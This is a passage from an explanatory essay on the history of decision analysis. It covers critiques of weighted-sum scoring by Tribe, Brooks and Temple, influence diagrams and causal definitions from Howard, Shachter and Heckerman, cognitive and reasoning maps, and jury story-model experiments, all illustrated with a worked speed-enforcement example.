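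The division is incomplete, because choosing a measure involves a value judgement. Keeney showed this with the objective of minimising loss of life. Counting deaths gives equal weight to the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old. Counting expected years lost, 66 for the child and 6 for the older person, gives the child's death eleven times the weight. An engineer who reports only one of these figures therefore makes part of the council's value judgement for it.

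The physicist Harvey Brooks doubted that analysis of this kind could settle real disputes. He gave his reasons in *Environmental Decision Making*, a chapter about the proposed Tocks Island Dam on the Delaware River, in the collection *When Values Conflict* (1976), by Tribe, Schelling and Voss. He argued that if the groups in a dispute weight their objectives differently enough, the same analysis will leave open a wide range of policies that reason alone cannot narrow. He added that many of the values at stake were poorly defined and that their names meant very different things to different participants. But this is a limit on any analysis, because a group that drops weighted sums will still disagree about the dam.

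### Plastic trees

In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County officials put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs down the middle of a boulevard, where a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones. Tribe asked what was wrong with this in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, an essay first published in 1974 and revised for the same collection. If people can learn to like plastic trees as much as real ones, an analysis of what people want gives no reason to pay for real ones.

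Tribe conceded that the logic of the techniques does not exclude other values. Analysts studying the Delaware estuary had translated the benefits of cleaner water for swimmers, anglers and boaters into dollars. Someone who also cared about the fish for their own sake could specify a standard of water quality, and the analyst could calculate the cost of meeting it. Tribe thought that such values usually got lost because analysts work for clients in a dispute, and those clients do not include future generations or wildlife.

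A choice can change the values people judge it by, which is a harder problem for the separation of facts from values. Tribe suggested that many people have only vague ideas of what they want until they start looking for ways to get it, much as Lindblom thought that officials choose goals and policies together. Suppose residents now value real trees 10 points more than plastic ones, and real trees cost 4 points more. Real trees are then the better choice by 6 points. But if the county puts up plastic ones, and after 20 years the residents value both equally, they will judge that plastic was better by 4 points. The analyst can include this change of taste in the prediction, but the calculation still has only one u and does not show whether present or future tastes should count. Tribe thought that shifting goals made analysis more valuable, as a way to reveal those goals.

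Tribe also objected that analysis treats every value as something a person wants. A man who feels a duty to protect a wilderness from strip mining may find himself arguing in court that hikers would miss the view. Even if he wins, Tribe argued, he may feel that he saved the wilderness because it meant giving up little else he wanted, and no longer out of duty. An analysis that considers only outcomes does not distinguish between these two reasons.

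An analyst can partly meet this objection by scoring how a decision is made. The Swiss wastewater study did this by including how much say citizens would have in infrastructure decisions. But giving duty a score and a weight would treat it as one more preference, which is what Tribe objected to. He also predicted that talking about nature in terms of human wants would weaken people's sense of obligation to it. He supported this psychological claim with the example of the strip mine rather than with data.

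### Adding seconds to grams

Separating predictions from values defends the theory, but not the way most people use weighted sums. Keeney's weakest step was measuring preferences, but on an everyday score sheet it is predicting consequences. A committee that puts "chance of success" in one column and "benefit" in the next has weights but no model of what will happen, so it can easily repeat the foundation's mistake.

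Elliot Temple, who calls his philosophy Critical Fallibilism, objects to adding the factors together. In *Multi Factor Decision Making Math*, posted online in the early 2020s, he argues that adding a pet's price to its cuteness is like adding seconds to grams. He accepts that people can convert one factor into another in narrow settings. Chess programs, for example, count a knight as 3.25 pawns and a queen as 9.75, and play better than any human. But he argues that in ordinary life no particular amount of cuteness is worth a dollar. Converting both into points of "goodness" does not help, he says, because anyone who could do that could also convert cuteness directly into dollars. He suspects that people adjust the weights until the answer looks right, as when people ranking colleges start from the belief that Harvard is good.

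A commenter on a related post, *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, replied that a weighted sum adds the value of apples to the value of oranges, not the fruit themselves. The theorems of Debreu and of Luce and Tukey support this reply, and health economists rely on the kind of trade-offs those theorems require. If someone finds ten years with moderate pain as good as eight years in perfect health, each year with pain counts as 0.8 of a healthy year.

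Temple answered that these methods rely on people somehow knowing how to compare different things, and do not explain how they could find out. This resembles Simon's doubt that people have weights, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who fills in a score sheet. But it does not show that adding scores is mathematically invalid for someone who can make these comparisons.

Temple's own method turns each factor into a pass or a fail, written as 1 or 0, and multiplies the results, so that a single fail rejects the option. This works like Simon's separate aspiration levels, and Temple notes the resemblance to satisficing. If the foundation requires at least a 40% chance of success and a benefit of at least 40, only the middling project passes. But the rule would also reject a project with a 35% chance of a benefit of 100, whose expected benefit of 35 is higher than the middling project's 25. Like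 the average, separate limits ignore how the two factors combine. Temple's method also allows a single limit on expected benefit, but the foundation would have to predict consequences before it could apply one.

Temple's ideas draw on the Theory of Constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt developed for factories. *Critical Fallibilism and Theory of Constraints* argues that a factor with spare capacity should not affect the result. For example, a clinic with enough doctors for 100 patients a day but enough rooms for only 60 can treat 60. Hiring more doctors would not help anyone, but a score sheet with a column for staff would award points for it. If the clinic instead scores the number of patients it can treat, the extra doctors add no points.

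Temple reports that Goldratt's advice on pros and cons was to trace causes before judging anything. Someone thinking of buying a boat should list every drawback, work out step by step how buying the boat would lead to it, and look for a change that would prevent it. If the boat would sit unused because the harbour is two hours away, the buyer might find a mooring closer to home. This can turn up a better option than any on the original list, which adding up scores cannot do. But Goldratt would have people buy the boat only if they had solved every problem. Some problems, such as the price, never go away entirely, so the buyer still has to decide how much money a summer of sailing is worth.

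## 1976 to today: models that show how factors affect one another

Tracing causes step by step, as Goldratt advised the boat buyer to do, shows what a choice may lead to but not how likely each step is. In the mid-1970s, analysts at the Stanford Research Institute in California found a way to draw the steps and attach probabilities to them. The US Defense Department's research agency had given the institute a $155,000 contract in June 1974, according to the institute's *Software Development for Decision Analysis*. In a 1976 report on the work, Allen Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Thomas Rice presented the influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and values with arrows showing which of them affect others.

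Howard and Matheson then wrote *Influence Diagrams* (2005), the paper that made the method known. They wanted a description that computers could process and people in all walks of life could understand. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had to make some effort to find the 1981 technical report, so the journal *Decision Analysis* printed the paper in 2005.

Before influence diagrams, analysts mostly used decision trees, which show every possible sequence of choices and outcomes as a separate path. With ten uncertain events that each have two possible outcomes, a tree has 1,024 paths for each option. An influence diagram shows the same events as ten ovals.

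### From enforcement to deaths

A council deciding whether to enforce a speed limit could draw two chains:

enforcement → speed → deaths → value

enforcement → cost → value

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* sets out the drawing conventions. Decisions go in rectangles and uncertain quantities in ovals. A double oval holds a quantity that other factors determine completely, as enforcement determines cost here. The value goes in a rounded rectangle.

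An arrow's meaning depends on where it points. An arrow into an uncertain quantity means its probabilities may depend on whatever the arrow comes from, and an arrow into the value marks something the person cares about. An arrow into a decision means the person will know the quantity before choosing, as someone might see a weather forecast before booking a holiday. Arrows must not form a loop, and the person must remember earlier decisions and observations.

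The strongest assumptions in a diagram are expressed by the arrows left out. No arrow runs directly from enforcement to deaths, so once the council knows the speed, it should learn nothing more about deaths from knowing whether there was enforcement. Such an assumption can be expensive if it is wrong. A standard 1956 model of contract bidding implied that once a company knows its own bid, it can learn nothing more about the contract's worth from its rivals' bids. But a company that wins has often bid too much. According to Shachter, oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three researchers found the mistake in 1971.

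Suppose engineers expect 10 deaths a year if speeds are low and 20 if speeds are high, and think enforcement would raise the chance of low speeds from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Plan | Chance of low speeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 |
| Enforcement | 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 |

A computer evaluates the diagram by removing one node at a time. It replaces deaths with the expected number at each speed, then averages over speeds to get 16 expected deaths without enforcement and 13 with it. Only the decision is left, and the computer picks the plan with the higher expected value. If the council would pay $1 million to prevent a death and enforcement costs $2 million a year, preventing three deaths is worth $3 million and the net gain is $1 million.

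The value node can hold any of the multi-attribute utility functions that Keeney and Raiffa described. Shachter draws Keeney's hierarchy of objectives for car safety as an influence diagram that an analyst could attach to a larger one. In the council's diagram, no arrow runs directly from speed to value, so speed gets no weight of its own and the council cannot count deaths twice. If fast traffic also frightens children, the council can add an arrow from speed to fear and another from fear to value. To include a barrier down the middle of the road, the council would add an arrow from the barrier to deaths, and the engineers would estimate deaths for four combinations of speed and barrier instead of for two speeds.

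The council still has to decide how much money preventing a death is worth. Enforcement is the better plan only if the figure is more than about $667,000, and nothing to the left of the value node helps the council set it. All the difficulties of measuring weights therefore remain.

### Arrows that are not causes

Shachter gives the example of two diagrams of a fuel tank and its gauge, one with an arrow from the tank to the gauge and the other with the arrow reversed. Both describe the probabilities equally well, because a full tank makes a high reading likely and vice versa. But filling the tank moves the needle, while pushing the needle up by hand doesn't add fuel. *Influence Diagrams*, an introductory appendix, reports that Howard later preferred the word "relevance" to "influence" for this reason.

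The council has to know whether each arrow in its model stands for a cause or only a correlation. Roads with slow traffic may have fewer deaths because they run through towns with hospitals close by. If so, slowing the traffic elsewhere would save fewer lives than the council would expect from the figures.

In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, defined causes by what a decision can change. They call x unaffected by the decisions D given C if, whenever C turns out the same, x turns out the same whatever the person decides. The set C then causes x with respect to D if

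x is affected by D

x is unaffected by D given C

no smaller part of C meets the second condition

By this definition, speed causes deaths if enforcement changes the number of deaths, but makes no difference to it once the speed is fixed.

An ordinary influence diagram can omit a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. Someone who bets on a fair coin has an even chance of winning with heads or tails, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though the bet affects whether they win a particular toss. The opposite error arises when an analyst leaves out a common cause. In one of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a gene affects both lung cancer and the state of the heart, and smoking affects only the cancer. If the analyst omits the gene, the diagram needs a path of arrows from smoking to the heart to get the probabilities right.

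Heckerman and Shachter corrected the first fault with causal influence diagrams, which require each quantity to be unaffected by the decisions given the quantities that point to it. They proved that in such a diagram, if every path from the decisions to x runs through C, the decisions do not affect x given C. The second fault can remain, so a path does not guarantee an effect. This definition of cause also depends on which decisions are available. The gene has no cause in this sense as long as nobody can alter it, but if gene therapy becomes an option, the therapy is a cause.

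The diagram can be refined to help the council decide whether to run a trial first. The original cannot show what it would be worth to know how fast people will drive under enforcement, because nobody can observe that before the council decides. In what Shachter calls canonical form, the analyst moves the uncertainty into something the decision does not affect, here how drivers would respond. Suppose enforcement never makes speeds rise. Then there is a 0.4 chance that speeds will be low anyway, a 0.3 chance that they will be low only with enforcement, and a 0.3 chance that they will be high regardless. A council that knew which case it faced would pay for enforcement only in the second, for an expected gain of 0.3 × (10 − 2), or $2.4 million. That is $1.4 million more than it could expect without that knowledge, so no trial can be worth more than $1.4 million.

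The engineers' original figures of 0.4 and 0.7 are not enough to settle this. If the speeds with and without enforcement were independent, the same calculation would give a limit of $2.36 million. The analyst therefore also has to ask for a judgement of what the same drivers would do under both plans.

Computer scientists largely adopted a related tool, the Bayesian network, which represents uncertain quantities but not decisions or values. Judea Pearl, who developed such networks, explains in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* that the original influence diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning research because they lacked a formal foundation for independence and efficient inference.

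### Axelrod's maps of arguments

Also in 1976, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published *Structure of Decision*, a book on the causal beliefs of policymakers. Axelrod and his contributors used documents, including the records of a British committee that discussed Persia in 1918, to draw what they called cognitive maps. Each point on a map is a concept. An arrow from one concept to another has a plus sign if the speaker believes that more of the first leads to more of the second, and a minus sign if the speaker believes it leads to less.

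Multiplying the signs along a chain gives its overall effect. Enforcement reduces speed and speed increases deaths, so the chain has one minus and enforcement reduces deaths. A councillor might object that enforcement makes drivers angry, that angry drivers vote down spending on roads, and that spending on roads prevents deaths. This chain has two minuses, so through it enforcement increases deaths. The two chains conflict, and signs alone cannot show which is stronger.

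A map like this lets a reader check whether a speaker's conclusion follows from their beliefs. It doesn't show whether those beliefs are true, and it has no probabilities, so a reader can't use it to compare the saving from lower speeds with the harm from lost funding.

### Evaluating options on the map itself

Analysts later used causal maps at the start of multi-attribute studies. A group might build a map with hundreds of concepts, and the analyst would use the goals that the arrows led to as attributes and score each option with an additive model. Rodrigues, Montibeller and colleagues, in *Modelling Multicriteria Value Interactions with Reasoning Maps*, object that the model loses the rich interactions along the causal chains. For example, a group may have worked out how enforcement leads to fewer deaths, but the model scores each option only on deaths.

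Keeney could answer that the chains of cause and effect belong in the prediction of consequences, where an influence diagram would show them. That is a good answer if someone builds a model to make the prediction. But when people in a workshop score the ends by judgement, the map of those chains may not affect the scores at all.

Montibeller and colleagues proposed reasoning maps in 2008 so that the analyst could keep the map and evaluate options on it. The analyst measures each option only on the concepts where the chains begin. People describe performance and the strength of each link in words such as weak, moderate and strong, and the analyst uses ordinal rules to trace the results along the arrows to the ends. Under one simple rule, a chain is as strong as its weakest part. If cameras provide strong enforcement and signs moderate enforcement, and enforcement has a moderate effect on speed,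 both plans rate as moderate.

The method requires only easy judgements, but as the tie shows, its scale can be too coarse to rank the options, a problem that Rodrigues and colleagues call indistinction. The method also cannot show how much better one option is than another, which the council needs to know if cameras cost more. Conflicting chains cause another problem, indetermination, as they did on Axelrod's maps.

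To remove negative links, Rodrigues and colleagues replace a concept with its opposite, for example "road spending" with "lack of road spending". For simplicity, they assume that the logical opposite is also the opposite in a person's mind. To get numbers, they use MACBETH, a procedure that converts verbal judgements of how attractive one thing is compared with another into a numerical scale. They then combine the inputs at each point of the map using an adapted version of Keeney and Raiffa's multilinear form, which allows for interactions between the inputs.

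Working point by point requires many fewer questions. A single multilinear function of six factors has 64 constants. If three factors feed into one intermediate concept and three into another, and these two concepts feed into the end, the three functions have 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 constants. The saving depends on the map being right, since a factor in one group can no longer interact separately with a factor in the other. Rodrigues and colleagues used the method to help build an index of population health, which shows that people can answer the questions but not that the index is better than a weighted sum.

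Their maps also exclude loops, such as deaths leading to enforcement that then reduces deaths. Rival methods allow loops by running the map as a simulation until the numbers settle. Rodrigues and colleagues object that these methods often turn verbal descriptions of strength into numbers arbitrarily, and that most of them leave the options off the map.

Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees*, return to extracting values from a map, but with explicit steps. They turn the cognitive map into a map of values, then a map of ends and means, and finally a value tree, which divides broad values into narrower ones. Each item in a value tree can belong to only one broader value, so the last step loses information. For example, lower speeds may serve both safety and quiet, but a tree has to put them under one of the two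 or list them twice, which can lead to double counting.

Tosunlu and colleagues applied the method to the conflict between Turks and Kurds. They argue that each side in a severe conflict should have its own map, because the parties may refuse even to discuss the problem together. The exercise produced new options for each perspective and pointed to possible common ground, but it could not show whether the parties would accept those options.

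### Stories in the jury room

If people naturally explain events by their causes, causal models may suit them better than score sheets. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Abelson suggested that people decide with the help of scripts, sequences of events they have learned to expect. For example, a professor might reject a graduate school applicant for resembling an earlier student who failed badly, without weighing the applicant's grades against letters of recommendation. In 1977 Slovic and colleagues called the idea highly speculative, though they thought it deserved study.

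Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie collected better evidence from people acting as jurors, and review it in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). They proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. In interviews, jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories, but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts. In a second study, people were more likely to say they had heard a sentence if it fitted the story behind their own verdict, even when they had never heard it. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged that these people could have decided first and then made up a story to justify the decision.

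A third experiment tested whether stories affect verdicts. People listened to a recorded summary of a murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the events, which makes a story easy to construct, or in the order witnesses gave them. The table shows how many people chose a murder verdict.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
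|---|---|---|
| In story order | 59% | 78% |
| In witness order | 31% | 63% |

Everyone heard the same 100 sentences, so a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each sentence would predict the same rate in every condition. The 47-point difference between the highest and lowest rates is strong evidence against such a sum. It is weaker evidence against a sum whose weights can change, because people may understand and remember evidence better when it comes in order, and so give it more weight.

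Pennington and Hastie point to similar reasoning in medicine. Early computer programs for diagnosis matched a list of symptoms to a list of diseases. Later ones built a causal account of how the patient had become ill, including the order in which symptoms appeared. Doctors who think aloud while making a diagnosis also build explanations.

However, a juror or a doctor is working out what has happened, while someone choosing a flat is deciding what they want. In 2009, York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman published experiments that came closer to studying choice. People read that men who do housework tend to be healthier than men who don't. Some also read that housework is good exercise, while others read that men who care about equality tend to care about their health. People were more likely to recommend housework to a friend if they had read the exercise explanation, although both groups had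 read the same statistics.

The participants used causes to predict what an action would achieve, as Heckerman and Shachter's definition requires, but they may still have added up the consequences afterwards. The experiments therefore support including causal links in a prediction, but do not show how people trade one predicted consequence against another.

### What more arrows cost

Every arrow requires numbers. If an uncertain quantity has two possible states and arrows from three other two-state quantities, an expert must supply eight probabilities, one for each combination of those three quantities' states. With ten arrows, the expert must supply 1,024.

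Errors also build up along a chain. Enforcement saves an expected three lives because it raises the chance of low speeds by 0.3 and low speeds save ten lives. If the engineers have overestimated each effect by only a quarter, the true figures are 0.24 and eight, and enforcement saves an expected 1.92 lives. At $1 million per life, that is no longer worth $2 million.

A missing arrow can cause a larger error. Suppose enforcement pushes some drivers onto side streets, where two more people die each year. The saving falls to one life and the plan loses $1 million. A comparison of all deaths in similar towns before and after enforcement would include deaths on the side streets, even if nobody had thought of them. Where such figures exist, the council may do better to use them directly than to build a longer chain. The chain is more useful when the road differs from those in the other towns, for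 instance because it has a barrier.

Two of the influence diagram's inventors soon tried to reduce the work of building models. In *Decision Structuring Aid*, Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977) called model building the most time-consuming and difficult part of decision analysis. They had found that analysts often spent much of their effort on aspects of a problem that hardly affected the decision. But leaving out a major factor was just as serious, since no amount of analysis could make up for the omission.

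Merkhofer and colleagues designed their solution for naval commanders and based it on decision trees. It starts with a very small model. The commander gives a rough range for how well each option might turn out, and the computer calculates where more detail would be most likely to change the choice. It then prompts an assistant to ask, for example, whether any event could cause the commander to lose more aircraft in an air strike. If the commander thinks of one, the computer tests whether it could affect the decision before anyone adds it to the model. Merkhofer and colleagues had tried this only informally, and they themselves judged the resulting models satisfactory.

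The council could use the same test. If the engineers are confident that enforcement would save between 2.5 and 4 lives a year, and the council would pay $1 million for each life saved, enforcement is worth its $2 million cost anywhere in that range. More detail about how drivers respond would not change the decision.
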